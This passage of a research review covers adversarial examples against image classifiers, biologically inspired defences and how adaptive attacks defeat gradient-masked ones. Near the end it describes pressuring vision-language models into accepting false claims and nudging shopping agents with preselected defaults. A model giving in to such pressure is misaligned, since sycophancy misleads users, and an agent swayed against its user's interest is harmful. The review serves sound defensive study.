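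Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 of the images without a time limit, so that every image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the two categories were the predictions of two classifiers.

Reznik and colleagues found the noise ceiling by predicting each participant's answer from the majority answer of the other nine who saw the same image. Suppose eight people call an image a lion and two call it a golden retriever. Whichever person is left out, most of the others say "lion", so the prediction is right for eight of the ten. The ceiling for that image is therefore 80%, since no model could do better with only one answer per image.

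| Images and answers | Agreement of robust classifiers with participants | Agreement of the other participants' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Images made to set the classifier against another | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same images, answers rated "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| The same images, where all ten participants agreed | 45.3–54.5% | 100% |
| All 1,008 images, 17 further robust classifiers | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

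The classifiers did no better when people were certain or unanimous, so ambiguous pictures cannot explain the low figures. On a finer measure that took account of confidence, the two convolutional networks corresponded weakly with people (0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the other two classifiers showed no statistically significant correspondence.

However, participants had no "neither" option, so they may have picked the better-fitting label without seeing the picture as a real object, as with Zhou and Firestone's fooling images. The certainty ratings reduce this concern here, but some of the agreement may still come from participants making the same guess.

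### How the choice of images affects the percentages

The design partly explains why the scores are near 50%, the level expected of a classifier that knows nothing about human categories. The two classifiers in a contest always give opposite answers and the participant has to choose one, so each response agrees with exactly one classifier. All four classifiers took part in the same number of contests, so their scores (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%) have to average about 50%, however good or bad the classifiers are.

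The design does not predetermine any one classifier's score. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed one classifier's preferences but disagreed with each other as much as real people did. That classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images made to target it. None of the four classifiers came near this score with real participants, so none shares people's category boundaries on these images.

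The figures near 50% do not measure how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary pictures. Four classifiers that matched people on almost everything could produce the same figures, because the search would find the rare images on which one of them was wrong. If they were wrong about equally often, each would win half its contests. A single run could examine up to 11,000 candidates. The results do show that each classifier makes confident errors that are easy to find, since eight runs per combination were enough for 991 of the 1,008 images. For security, this matters more than how rare the errors are, because an attacker can also run a search.

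The comparison with the human majority is also uneven, because the researchers could search for images that expose a particular classifier's peculiarities but could not do the same for a particular person. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual observers might also have peculiarities that such a search would reveal.

The 17 further classifiers allow a fairer comparison, because none of them had a part in making or choosing the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between one participant and another. The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. (The 81.3% is lower than the 85.9% in the table because a single person is a less reliable guide than a majority. In the invented lion example, the majority is right for 80% of people, but two people picked at random agree only 64% of the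 time.)

Even this comparison probably understates how often the additional classifiers would agree with people on images chosen differently. Several are similar in design to the four used to make the images, and errors often transfer between similar models. The original four likewise agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made to separate other pairs. Any two of the 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single non-human way of classifying these images, and much of their mismatch with people varies from one classifier to the next.

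Among these 17 classifiers, agreement with people was not significantly related to accuracy under attack, accuracy on clean photographs or size, with rank correlations from −0.31 to 0.15. With so few classifiers, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. It included only robust classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training had brought them closer to people than ordinary training would have.

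### How large a network's categories are

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use geometry to argue that the mismatch with people causes adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from the set, they start with random noise and follow the network's gradient until its confidence in the class passes 0.9. They then estimate the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its members can vary.

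One of their two measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Two directions with equal variance give a dimension of 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the dimension is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation runs along one direction. The other measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

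Salvatore and colleagues applied these measures to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that Golan and colleagues also used. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 and the neighbour measure was at least 500, compared with about 10 and 20 for real photographs of a class. They call this an exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Samples from the ordinary network's "cat" set look like noise.

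They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. The set of images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and so did the set it matched to a string of random letters.

If a class fills almost the whole space of images, every image lies close to it, and a small change can push a photograph of a dog into the "cat" set. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a toy case in which the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened ball, with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

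(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius.

The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Two random images with 3,072 numbers each are therefore an average squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512 apart. An ellipsoid that extends far enough in d directions removes the distance along those directions and leaves only the distance along the other D − d. The second term adds some distance back if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the random image.

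With the sizes that Salvatore and colleagues chose, R is about 19.3. For d = 20, the second term is zero and the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509. For d = 1,536, half the dimensions, the squared distance is 256. For d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the squared distance is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

Salvatore and colleagues describe this as a fall from about 500 to about 50. The figure of 50 is correct for the ellipsoid. The formula gives 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, ignoring the narrow directions in which the random image sticks out furthest.

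Either way, the distance falls sharply, but the toy case does not reproduce real attacks. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps out of 255. Changing all 3,072 numbers by that much gives a squared distance of about 3, far short of 50.

The formula also casts doubt on the word "requires" in the paper's title. The most robust networks tested had a participation ratio of about 250, for which the formula gives a squared distance of 470. Reducing the ratio to a human-like 20 would raise this only to 509. In the toy case, then, a human-like dimension would add little distance, yet real networks with a ratio of about 250 still fail on more than a quarter of attacked images.

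The main evidence comes from 18 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to just over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and the search had to travel farther from random noise to reach them. Both results fit the theory, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet. But nobody had trained a network specifically to lower the dimension of its sets, so adversarial training could have increased robustness and reduced the dimension separately, or the lower dimension could be a by-product of robustness.

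The sampling method may also create some of the correlation. The search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as confidence passes 0.9. If a network reaches that level after a tiny change, its samples are still almost pure noise and have nearly the dimension of noise. If a network is robust to small changes, the search has to go farther, so the samples can become more alike.

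The confidence threshold adds to the problem because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes many photographs of cats from a robust network's "cat" set. Training networks directly for low dimension and then attacking them adaptively would better test whether low dimension causes robustness.

Salvatore and colleagues used photographs as a stand-in for human perception, which they did not measure. This makes the comparison uneven, because the network's set contains every image the network would accept, whereas the human set contains only images from a collection of photographs. People also recognise cats in drawings and through static on a screen. Faint static can vary independently in each of an image's 3,072 numbers without hiding the cat, so the human set also extends in every direction under the definition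 used for networks. Its participation ratio might stay low, because faint static adds little variance, but the low dimension of photographs mostly reflects what cameras record.

Salvatore and colleagues show images sampled from a network with 43% robust accuracy, and none is recognisable. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals, such as a horse, a dog and a deer from a network with 71% robust accuracy. These came from the classes with the lowest dimension. Salvatore and colleagues judged the images by eye, which should be enough to tell a horse from noise. A network can therefore resist a good share of attacks while still classifying pure noise as a cat with high confidence.

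### What robust networks share with human and primate vision

Feather and colleagues ran experiments with people using what they call model metamers. In colour vision research, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces almost the same activity at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, the researchers record the network's activity for a photograph, then adjust an image of random noise until its activity matches. From that stage on, the network processes the two images alike and gives them the same label. If the network discards only the information that people discard, people should recognise the object in the metamer too.

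About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks, even networks that ranked among the best at predicting brain activity. Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks were significantly easier to recognise. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues also found an improvement in most of the speech-recognition networks they trained adversarially. But metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural images or sounds in every network tested.

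Adversarial training therefore brings networks closer to people, but it is less clear that more robustness brings them closer still. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the rank correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, not statistically significant (p = 0.099). In another comparison, two modified networks were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better. Its designers had changed how it shrinks images between stages to avoid the distortions caused by sampling fine detail too coarsely. Feather and colleagues conclude that something in adversarial training other than robustness itself makes the metamers more recognisable.

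How well people recognised a network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks did. This fits Reznik and colleagues' finding that classifiers did better on images made to separate other pairs of classifiers. Both results suggest that each network is insensitive to some differences that people and other networks detect. Adversarial training appears to reduce this idiosyncrasy, since metamers from adversarially trained networks were also easier for other networks to recognise.

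In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in a monkey's brain, like artificial networks, are susceptible to adversarial perturbations. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition. An attacker needs a model of the target, so they fitted an adversarially trained network to predict each site's response. They used that model to make perturbations, showed them to the monkey, retrained the model on the responses, and repeated the cycle over six days. At the smallest perturbation size, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

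For each site, the researchers measured the largest change in response that they could cause with a perturbation of a given size, divided by how much the response normally varies between pictures. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites may be more sensitive than measured, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of them, whereas the researchers had complete knowledge of the artificial networks.

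The perturbations also overrode the sites' preferences. Sites fired at an average of 216 spikes per second for their most preferred category of image, but at 310 for pictures from their least preferred category after a somewhat larger perturbation. These altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category, so a perturbation can control a neuron without changing what a picture appears to show. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the monkey misidentified anything. An animal's judgement presumably depends on many sites together, so an attack on one may not be enough to change it.

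Brain scans provide similar evidence. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) used scans to identify which picture a person had been looking at, by translating brain activity into CLIP's internal description of images. Replacing standard CLIP with adversarially trained versions, with the rest of the method unchanged, increased correct identifications by up to 13% in relative terms. This shows that brain activity maps more easily onto the robust versions, but this comparison did not test whether those versions and people put images in the same categories.

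These findings are compatible with Reznik and colleagues' results because the experiments were designed to find different things. A perturbation that changes the judgements of a robust network and a person in the same way reveals a feature that both use, and the experiment can succeed even if they share only a few such features. A search for controversial images is designed to find images on which they disagree.

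Developers who want a classifier that sorts images as people do may need to train for that separately. Reznik and colleagues suggest using generative classifiers, which did well in Golan and colleagues' experiments. Other researchers report that generative classifiers built from text-to-image models rely on shape much as people do and make similar errors. No one has tested whether these classifiers' category boundaries also match people's on ImageNet.

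## Tests of defences modelled on human and primate vision

People recognise objects despite perturbations that fool ordinary neural networks, so engineers have tried to copy the parts of biological vision that might explain this. Some put a simulation of early visual cortex in front of a network. Others train the network to match recorded neural activity, to reproduce the spread of answers people give, or to learn from images blurred and paled to mimic infant vision. Each method counts as a defence only if it makes a network more robust to an adaptive attack than an otherwise identical network without it.

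### A simulated visual cortex in front of the network

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, then attacked the same networks. Networks that predicted the responses better also withstood the attacks better (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks).

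This correlation led them to build VOneNet, which replaces the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of V1. Its 512 filters each respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation, with settings drawn at random from distributions that physiologists have measured in primates. Half act like the brain's "simple cells", which pass on positive responses and drop negative ones. The other half act like "complex cells", whose response depends less on exactly where a stripe falls.

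The model then adds random noise, because a real neuron responds differently each time it receives the same image. The variance of a neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its average, so a unit with response r passes on

r + √r · z

where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to an average of 0.324 spikes, the figure for monkey neurons over 25 milliseconds. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. The layers after the V1 model learn from ImageNet in the usual way.

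The control was ResNet50, a common convolutional network, trained in the same way. Under white-box attacks, ResNet50 had an average accuracy of 16.4%, compared with 51.1% for VOneNet, which adds the V1 front end, and 52.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet50. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 62.4%, compared with 71.7% for VOneNet and 75.6% for the ordinary ResNet50.

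However, the attacks were very weak. When Dapello and colleagues capped the change to each pixel, they set the cap between a quarter of a step and one step out of 255. An ordinary image file can't store a quarter of a step. The adversarially trained network had learned from attacks capped at 4 steps, a common limit for ImageNet.

Dapello and colleagues also removed or altered one component at a time. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, most of the 34.7-point gain. Replacing the monkey-derived filter settings with uniformly random ones made no measurable difference under attack. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) similarly found that VOneNet was only marginally less robust with ordinary Gaussian noise than with neuron-like noise.

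The improvement in robustness comes from some combination of striped filters and noise, which doesn't have to follow the monkey data closely. Resemblance to V1 can't be the whole explanation, because the versions with and without noise predicted V1 neurons about equally well, but the version with noise was far more robust. Noise alone doesn't explain it either, since adding it to an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of the full improvement.

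Biological detail may matter more for ordinary image corruptions such as blur, static and fog. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that uniformly random filter settings reduced robustness to corruptions by a relative 8.72%. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) modelled the stages of vision before the cortex and also tested corruptions, using V1 models with the noise removed. But the benefit is inconsistent. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, the V1 front end made no significant difference to how well blur-trained networks recognised filtered images.

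Good performance on corrupted images is also weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Dapello and colleagues compared four networks, including one trained on noise and on photographs with swapped textures. That network scored highest on corrupted images, at 52.6%, but only 17.3% under attack, barely above the ordinary network.

### How hidden gradients make a defence look strong

The standard white-box test is projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method. Under gradient masking, the gradient is nearly zero or points in an unhelpful direction, so PGD misses images that would fool the model.

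*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), an example from outside biology, added a small trainable front end to ordinary classifiers. One model correctly classified 91% of unaltered images and 88% under standard PGD. Two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used collection of strong attacks, lowered its accuracy only to 75%.

Accuracy fell much further under attacks that avoided the model's own gradient. It dropped to 1% under an attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, and to 5% when the attackers estimated the gradient from the model's outputs alone. An adaptive attack reduced it to zero by running images through the real front end but using a simple approximation of it to compute the gradient. Every part of the model was differentiable, so the gradient masking would have been easy to miss. Such masking can be detected when an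 attacker with less information does more damage than one with full access.

Random noise also makes the gradient change from one run to the next, so a tester attacking the model has to average it over several runs. Averaging over ten runs reduces the random error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The other problem is that attacks stop too early. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that AutoAttack was designed for models without randomness, and that each of its attacks usually ends at the first misclassification. Suppose a noisy model misclassifies an altered image on three viewings in ten, and the attack stops at one of those errors. When the tester shows the image again, the model will probably classify it correctly, and the image will count as a success for the defence. A few more steps might have produced an image that the model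 always gets wrong.

Dapello and colleagues took the main precautions against gradient masking. They computed gradients through the V1 model, averaged ten gradients at each step and confirmed that larger attack budgets drove accuracy to zero. When they switched off the noise during both the attack and the test, more than half of the gain remained. Training with noise had therefore changed what the later layers learned, so masking doesn't explain most of VOneNet's result. The size of the attacks raises a more serious doubt.

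### The same front end at the usual budget

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10 with the standard perturbation budget of 8/255. They attached it to a small three-layer network and averaged ten gradients at each step of PGD. They also built a rival front end that uses no animal recordings, based on wavelets, a mathematical method of breaking an image into patterns at several scales.

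| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 front end, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelet front end, Gaussian noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The V1 network's 9.5% is slightly below the 10% a program would get by giving the same answer to every image. Su and Kempe still count it as a small but real benefit, because an ordinary network scores zero.

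The AutoAttack column shows why randomised defences are hard to assess. AutoAttack should reduce accuracy at least as much as 20 steps of PGD, and it does for the adversarially trained network. The two noisy networks appear to do much better under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the V1 network even scores higher than the adversarially trained one. But robust accuracy depends on the strongest attack, so the lower figure in each row is the one to use: 9.5% for the V1 network, 24.8% for the wavelet network and 26.2% for adversarial training. The wavelet network comes close to adversarial training but loses 12 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

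The title of Su and Kempe's paper overstates the contrast between wavelets and monkey vision. Both front ends break an image into patterns of different sizes and orientations, so the wavelet result supports a general approach that V1 also uses. It counts against the belief that engineers need the exact values measured in monkeys. Even this conclusion depends on the test. At the larger perturbation budget, replacing the neuron-like noise with Gaussian noise left the V1 network with no robustness to PGD, whereas on ImageNet with tiny budgets the substitution had hardly mattered. Su and Kempe used one small network and one dataset, so their figures don't apply directly to VOneNet.

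### Training towards recorded neural activity

Instead of building a model of the cortex by hand, researchers can record an animal's responses and train a network to imitate them. The network then has two goals, which it balances by minimising

L = L_class + λ · L_neural

where L_class measures errors in naming objects, L_neural measures the mismatch with the recordings and λ sets how much the mismatch counts.

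Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice to estimate which pairs of images the mouse brain treats as similar. They then penalised a neural network when its units responded differently to two images that drew similar responses from the mouse's neurons. Dapello and colleagues say that, on greyscale CIFAR images, this made the network more robust to both noise and white-box attacks. They caution that mice see much less sharply than primates, and that matching a whole pattern of activity doesn't reveal which feature of the cortex helped.

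The 2024 survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* describes a primate version of the method. Its developers trained one network to classify photographs and predict recordings from macaque V1 at the same time. The survey places this work under adversarial robustness and reports that the network attended more to the important parts of an image than to noise. However, the developers' main test used common distortions rather than attacks.

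Imitating neurons may also improve robustness only to a limited extent. The monkey neurons that Guo and colleagues attacked were no more robust than units in adversarially trained networks, so a network that copied them perfectly could copy their weaknesses too. If the animal resists attacks by combining signals from many neurons, training a network to match neurons one by one, or by overall similarity, might not reproduce that resistance.

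### Training on the spread of human labels

Most image collections give each photograph a single correct label, but people don't always agree on what a small or blurred photograph shows. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*, collected more than 500,000 judgements of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 50 per image. They then trained networks on the full spread of answers. If 80% of people called an image a cat and 20% called it a dog, those percentages became the target.

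This changes what the network gains from being confident. The usual training error for such an image is

−0.8 ln p(cat) − 0.2 ln p(dog)

where p is the probability the network gives to each class. A network that says 99% cat and 1% dog has an error of 0.93, while one that says 80% and 20% has an error of 0.50. With the single label "cat", the errors would be 0.01 and 0.22, so training would favour the overconfident answer.

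Peterson and colleagues reported that networks trained on labels recording human uncertainty generalised better to unfamiliar images and were more robust to attack than the same networks trained on single labels. The uncertainty labels contain information about which categories people find alike, so the better generalisation is easy to understand. It is less obvious why the networks were more robust to attack, because people's disagreement reflects ambiguity in the unaltered photographs, and most of those are not ambiguous. The labels contain no information about how to classify a clear photograph of a cat after someone alters it by 8 steps per pixel.

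The result also predates AutoAttack (2020) and later standards for adaptive testing. Label smoothing can make labels less certain without human judgements, by moving a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to all the others. To show that human judgement improves robustness, a study needs to compare labels based on it with smoothed labels as well as with single labels.

### Training that follows infant vision

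Newborns see blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images, and their vision improves over years. Children born with cataracts that were later removed can have lasting difficulty recognising how the parts of an object fit together, which suggests that this early stage is useful. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training schedule in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*.

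The researchers combined decades of measurements of visual sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to the age of 25. Each pass through the training images represented a period of development, two months in one version, so 150 passes covered 25 years. The images were blurred and faded in early passes and became progressively clearer. The matched control learned from sharp images throughout, and the researchers tested both models on sharp images.

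The largest effect was on shape bias, which is tested with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The score is the share of decisions that follow the shape. Adults score about 0.96. A standard ResNet50 trained on 1.5 million images scored 0.34, while versions with the infant schedule scored from 0.70 to 0.90. The version that scored 0.70 was also more accurate than the control on ordinary photographs (65.0% compared with 63.0%), but the version that scored 0.83 was 4.3 points less accurate.

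When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development, shape bias was lower than with the natural order, so the sequence of images matters as well as the mixture. When they used one aspect of development at a time, contrast alone raised shape bias to 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone, although earlier work had concentrated on blur.

Lu and colleagues also report higher resilience to adversarial attacks. Their infant schedule changes only the training images, so the finished network avoids the common problem of an added filter or noise hiding its gradient from an attacker. Training can still mask the gradient, as single-step adversarial training does, but a tester can attack the finished network with standard tools.

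A strong shape bias does not guarantee robustness, even if Wichmann and Geirhos are right that it helps to protect people. Training on photographs with swapped textures also increases shape bias, yet the network that Dapello and colleagues trained this way gained less than one point under attack. A network can follow an object's outline and still compute that outline from pixels in a way an attacker can exploit. Shape bias and robustness therefore need separate tests, which matters for the infant schedule because its largest measured gains are in shape bias.

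A second project, *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), applied a similar schedule to networks that learn from videos without labels. The schedule covers colour, sharpness and the smooth change of scenes over time. The paper reports better robustness to image corruptions, which again is not the same as resistance to attack.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) was inspired by eye movements. Even when people stare at one point, their eyes make tiny jumps, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of the scene. The classifier imitates this by making copies of an image at several resolutions, adding noise and small shifts, and processing the copies together. It also combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction often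 leaves those of earlier layers intact.

The classifier stops any one of these predictions from dominating by rescaling the scores and then taking a middle value, such as the median. Suppose three layers score a class at 1, 2 and 6. If an attacker raises the 6 to 60, the average rises from 3 to 21, but the median stays at 2.

The reported accuracy was unusually high for a method without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, with each pixel value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255, it was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, higher than any published defence at the time. As further evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when they changed an image by following the model's gradient towards a class, it began to look like that class to people, which normally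 happens only with robust networks.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-examined the defence and found that both its randomness and the way it combined predictions severely masked the gradient. Using standard adaptive techniques and the same budget, they reduced robust accuracy from 48% on CIFAR-100 and 62% on CIFAR-10 to below 15% on both.

Taking the median can cause masking. In the example above, a small change to the layer that scores 1 or the layer that scores 6 does not affect the result. The gradient therefore depends on only one layer, and that layer can change with each step and each new draw of noise. An attacker who follows this gradient makes little progress, although a perturbation that fools most of the layers may be possible. Attackers can get around this by averaging over the noise and attacking a smoother combination of the layers,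 then testing the finished image on the real defence.

The re-evaluation shows that a high AutoAttack score isn't enough to establish that a defence with random components is robust, and that a model's gradients can look meaningful to people despite severe gradient masking. It doesn't show that eye movements are useless to human vision, because it tested only one engineered version of them, in which the attacker knew the range of shifts and resolutions and could prepare for all of them.

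### Adversarial training with more data and computation

Adversarial training, the main alternative to these methods, does not draw on the study of vision. It takes a lot of computation, because a ten-step attack on every training image adds ten rounds of computation to each update. Engineers have improved it mostly by using larger networks, longer training and more images, including millions made by image generators.

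In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of data and fitted curves to predict robust accuracy. The curves showed that earlier record-holding networks had used computation inefficiently. With better choices of network size and data, their best network reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with pixel values changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. This was about 3 points above the previous record.

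The same curves predicted that accuracy would rise more slowly and level off near 90%. To find out why, the researchers showed people a small set of attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer looked like their original class.

The network misclassifies 26 of every 100 images. If people correctly label every image that the network does, their overall accuracy of 90% implies that they reject the original label on 10 of those 26. By this rough estimate, the attack changed or destroyed the object in more than a third of the network's remaining "errors". The estimate comes from a small test with tiny images, and people's answers to such images depend on how the experimenter asks. But it gives a concrete reason, which only human judgements could supply, not to treat 100% accuracy as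 the target.

RobustBench is the standard public leaderboard for these results. It ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and similar tests, and generally excludes models with random components, whose robustness AutoAttack can overestimate. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) added a step after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. This raised the best CIFAR-10 result from 73.71% to 75.28%. The paper also reported 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the budget is 4 steps.

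These figures are from 2024, and the leaderboard may have changed since. But the most robust networks in the 2026 experiments by Salvatore and colleagues and by Reznik and colleagues scored in a similar range.

The 75% figure can't be compared fairly with the V1 network's 9.5%, because Su and Kempe used a far smaller network. In their own comparison of networks of about the same size, adversarial training reached 26.2%. Adversarial training can also work together with a biological front end, as Dapello and colleagues suggested. To justify this combination, researchers would need to show that it beats adversarial training alone with the same amount of computation.

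### A retinal filter and brain alignment in 2026

Work on biological defences has continued. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception*, modelled the electrical connections between neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the retina. Each pixel becomes a cell, and current flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages:

I = g(V_neighbour − V_cell)

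where g is the strength of the connection. If one cell has a much higher voltage than those around it, current flows out and the difference shrinks, which smooths away isolated specks. The program simulates 300 milliseconds of this activity, takes each cell's peak voltage and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by about 8 of 255 brightness levels, classifiers with the retinal filter correctly classified 44% to 68% of attacked images. With other filters, such as image compression, accuracy was only about 10%. After training on images with random black and white specks, two of the three classifiers with the retinal filter reached 83% and 85% on attacked images, close to their accuracy without an attack.

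These attacks were not adaptive, because Yue and colleagues made the perturbations without passing gradients through the filter, then filtered the finished images. The two best classifiers did worse under a single-step attack with perturbations of about 4/255 (76% and 79%) than under the multi-step attack, which allowed perturbations twice as large. This suggests a problem with the multi-step attack, since a stronger attack that does less damage has usually failed to find effective perturbations.

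Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a network so that gradients could pass through it. Both kinds of attack succeeded with those gradients, and the advantage disappeared. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably masks the true gradient. They defend it by pointing out that the cortex sends no signals back to the retina, so the brain might benefit from the same arrangement.

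This argument is mistaken because the direction of signals in the brain doesn't determine what an attacker knows. Someone who has a copy of the filter can calculate how to change an image. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) already described adaptive testing as mandatory before anyone publishes a new defence. By that standard, the filter's robust accuracy is the accuracy measured with gradients passing through it, and Yue and colleagues' high figures apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

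Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, studied a different kind of attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They left the pictures unaltered and made false claims about them, for example that a picture showing a dog contained no dog. If the model disagreed, a second message applied more pressure, such as invented statistics or an appeal to authority. They measured sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, as the share of false claims that the model ended up accepting.

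They also measured how well each model's image-processing part predicted brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Across 12 models, those that better predicted activity in early visual cortex tended to accept fewer false claims (r = −0.441). The bootstrap confidence interval, from −0.740 to −0.031, excludes zero, but a permutation test gave p = 0.071. The correlation was strongest for claims that a visible object was absent (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). This was the only one of 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim with p below 0.05, and it wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

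Other features of the data make the link hard to interpret. All the claims were false, so a model that answered "disagree" to everything would seem perfectly resistant without using the image. The most resistant model accepted none of the claims at first, while a smaller model from the same family accepted 88.6%. Three other models each accepted exactly 80.7%, possibly because they were responding to the wording of the prompts rather than to the images.

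Shah and colleagues cite a separate study of 118 vision models that did use pixel perturbations. Models closer to human perception tended to be more robust, but the relationship was complex and depended on how closeness was measured. Such correlations can arise because adversarial training increases both robustness and resemblance to the brain, as it did in Dapello and colleagues' sample. To test their own finding more directly, Shah and colleagues propose training the image-processing part of a model so that its responses are closer to recordings from early visual cortex, then repeating the false claims. Adding an equal number of true claims would show whether the model had become better at checking the picture or just more likely to disagree.

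## Decision experiments on language-model agents

Choice experiments on AI agents resemble Shah and colleagues' test with unaltered pictures, because the options stay the same and only their presentation changes. Researchers took the method from behavioural decision research and now apply it to language models that shop, recommend products or grade other models' work.

### How a choice experiment on an agent works

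Suppose an agent has to pick one of three phone contracts for its user. Researchers run the task 100 times with no contract preselected, and the agent picks contract A 30 times. They run it another 100 times with the same contracts, prices and instructions, but with the box for A already ticked, and the agent picks A 70 times. The default raised A's share by 40 percentage points, about six times the standard error of 6.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

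Agents often favour the first option, so researchers shuffle the order. They also preselect each option equally often, because otherwise a contract's own appeal could be mistaken for the effect of making it the default. A language model can start each run with no memory of the last, which makes it easy to repeat an experiment thousands of times. But repetitions with the same three contracts show only how the model treats those contracts, so researchers also need to test a range of different ones.

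### When a nudge becomes an attack

Nudges are common in ordinary shops. A nudge becomes an attack when a seller or page author who controls the presentation uses it against the user's interest. If contract A costs more than an equally good contract B, the default in the example could make as many as 40 in 100 users overpay, particularly if they don't check the agent's choice.

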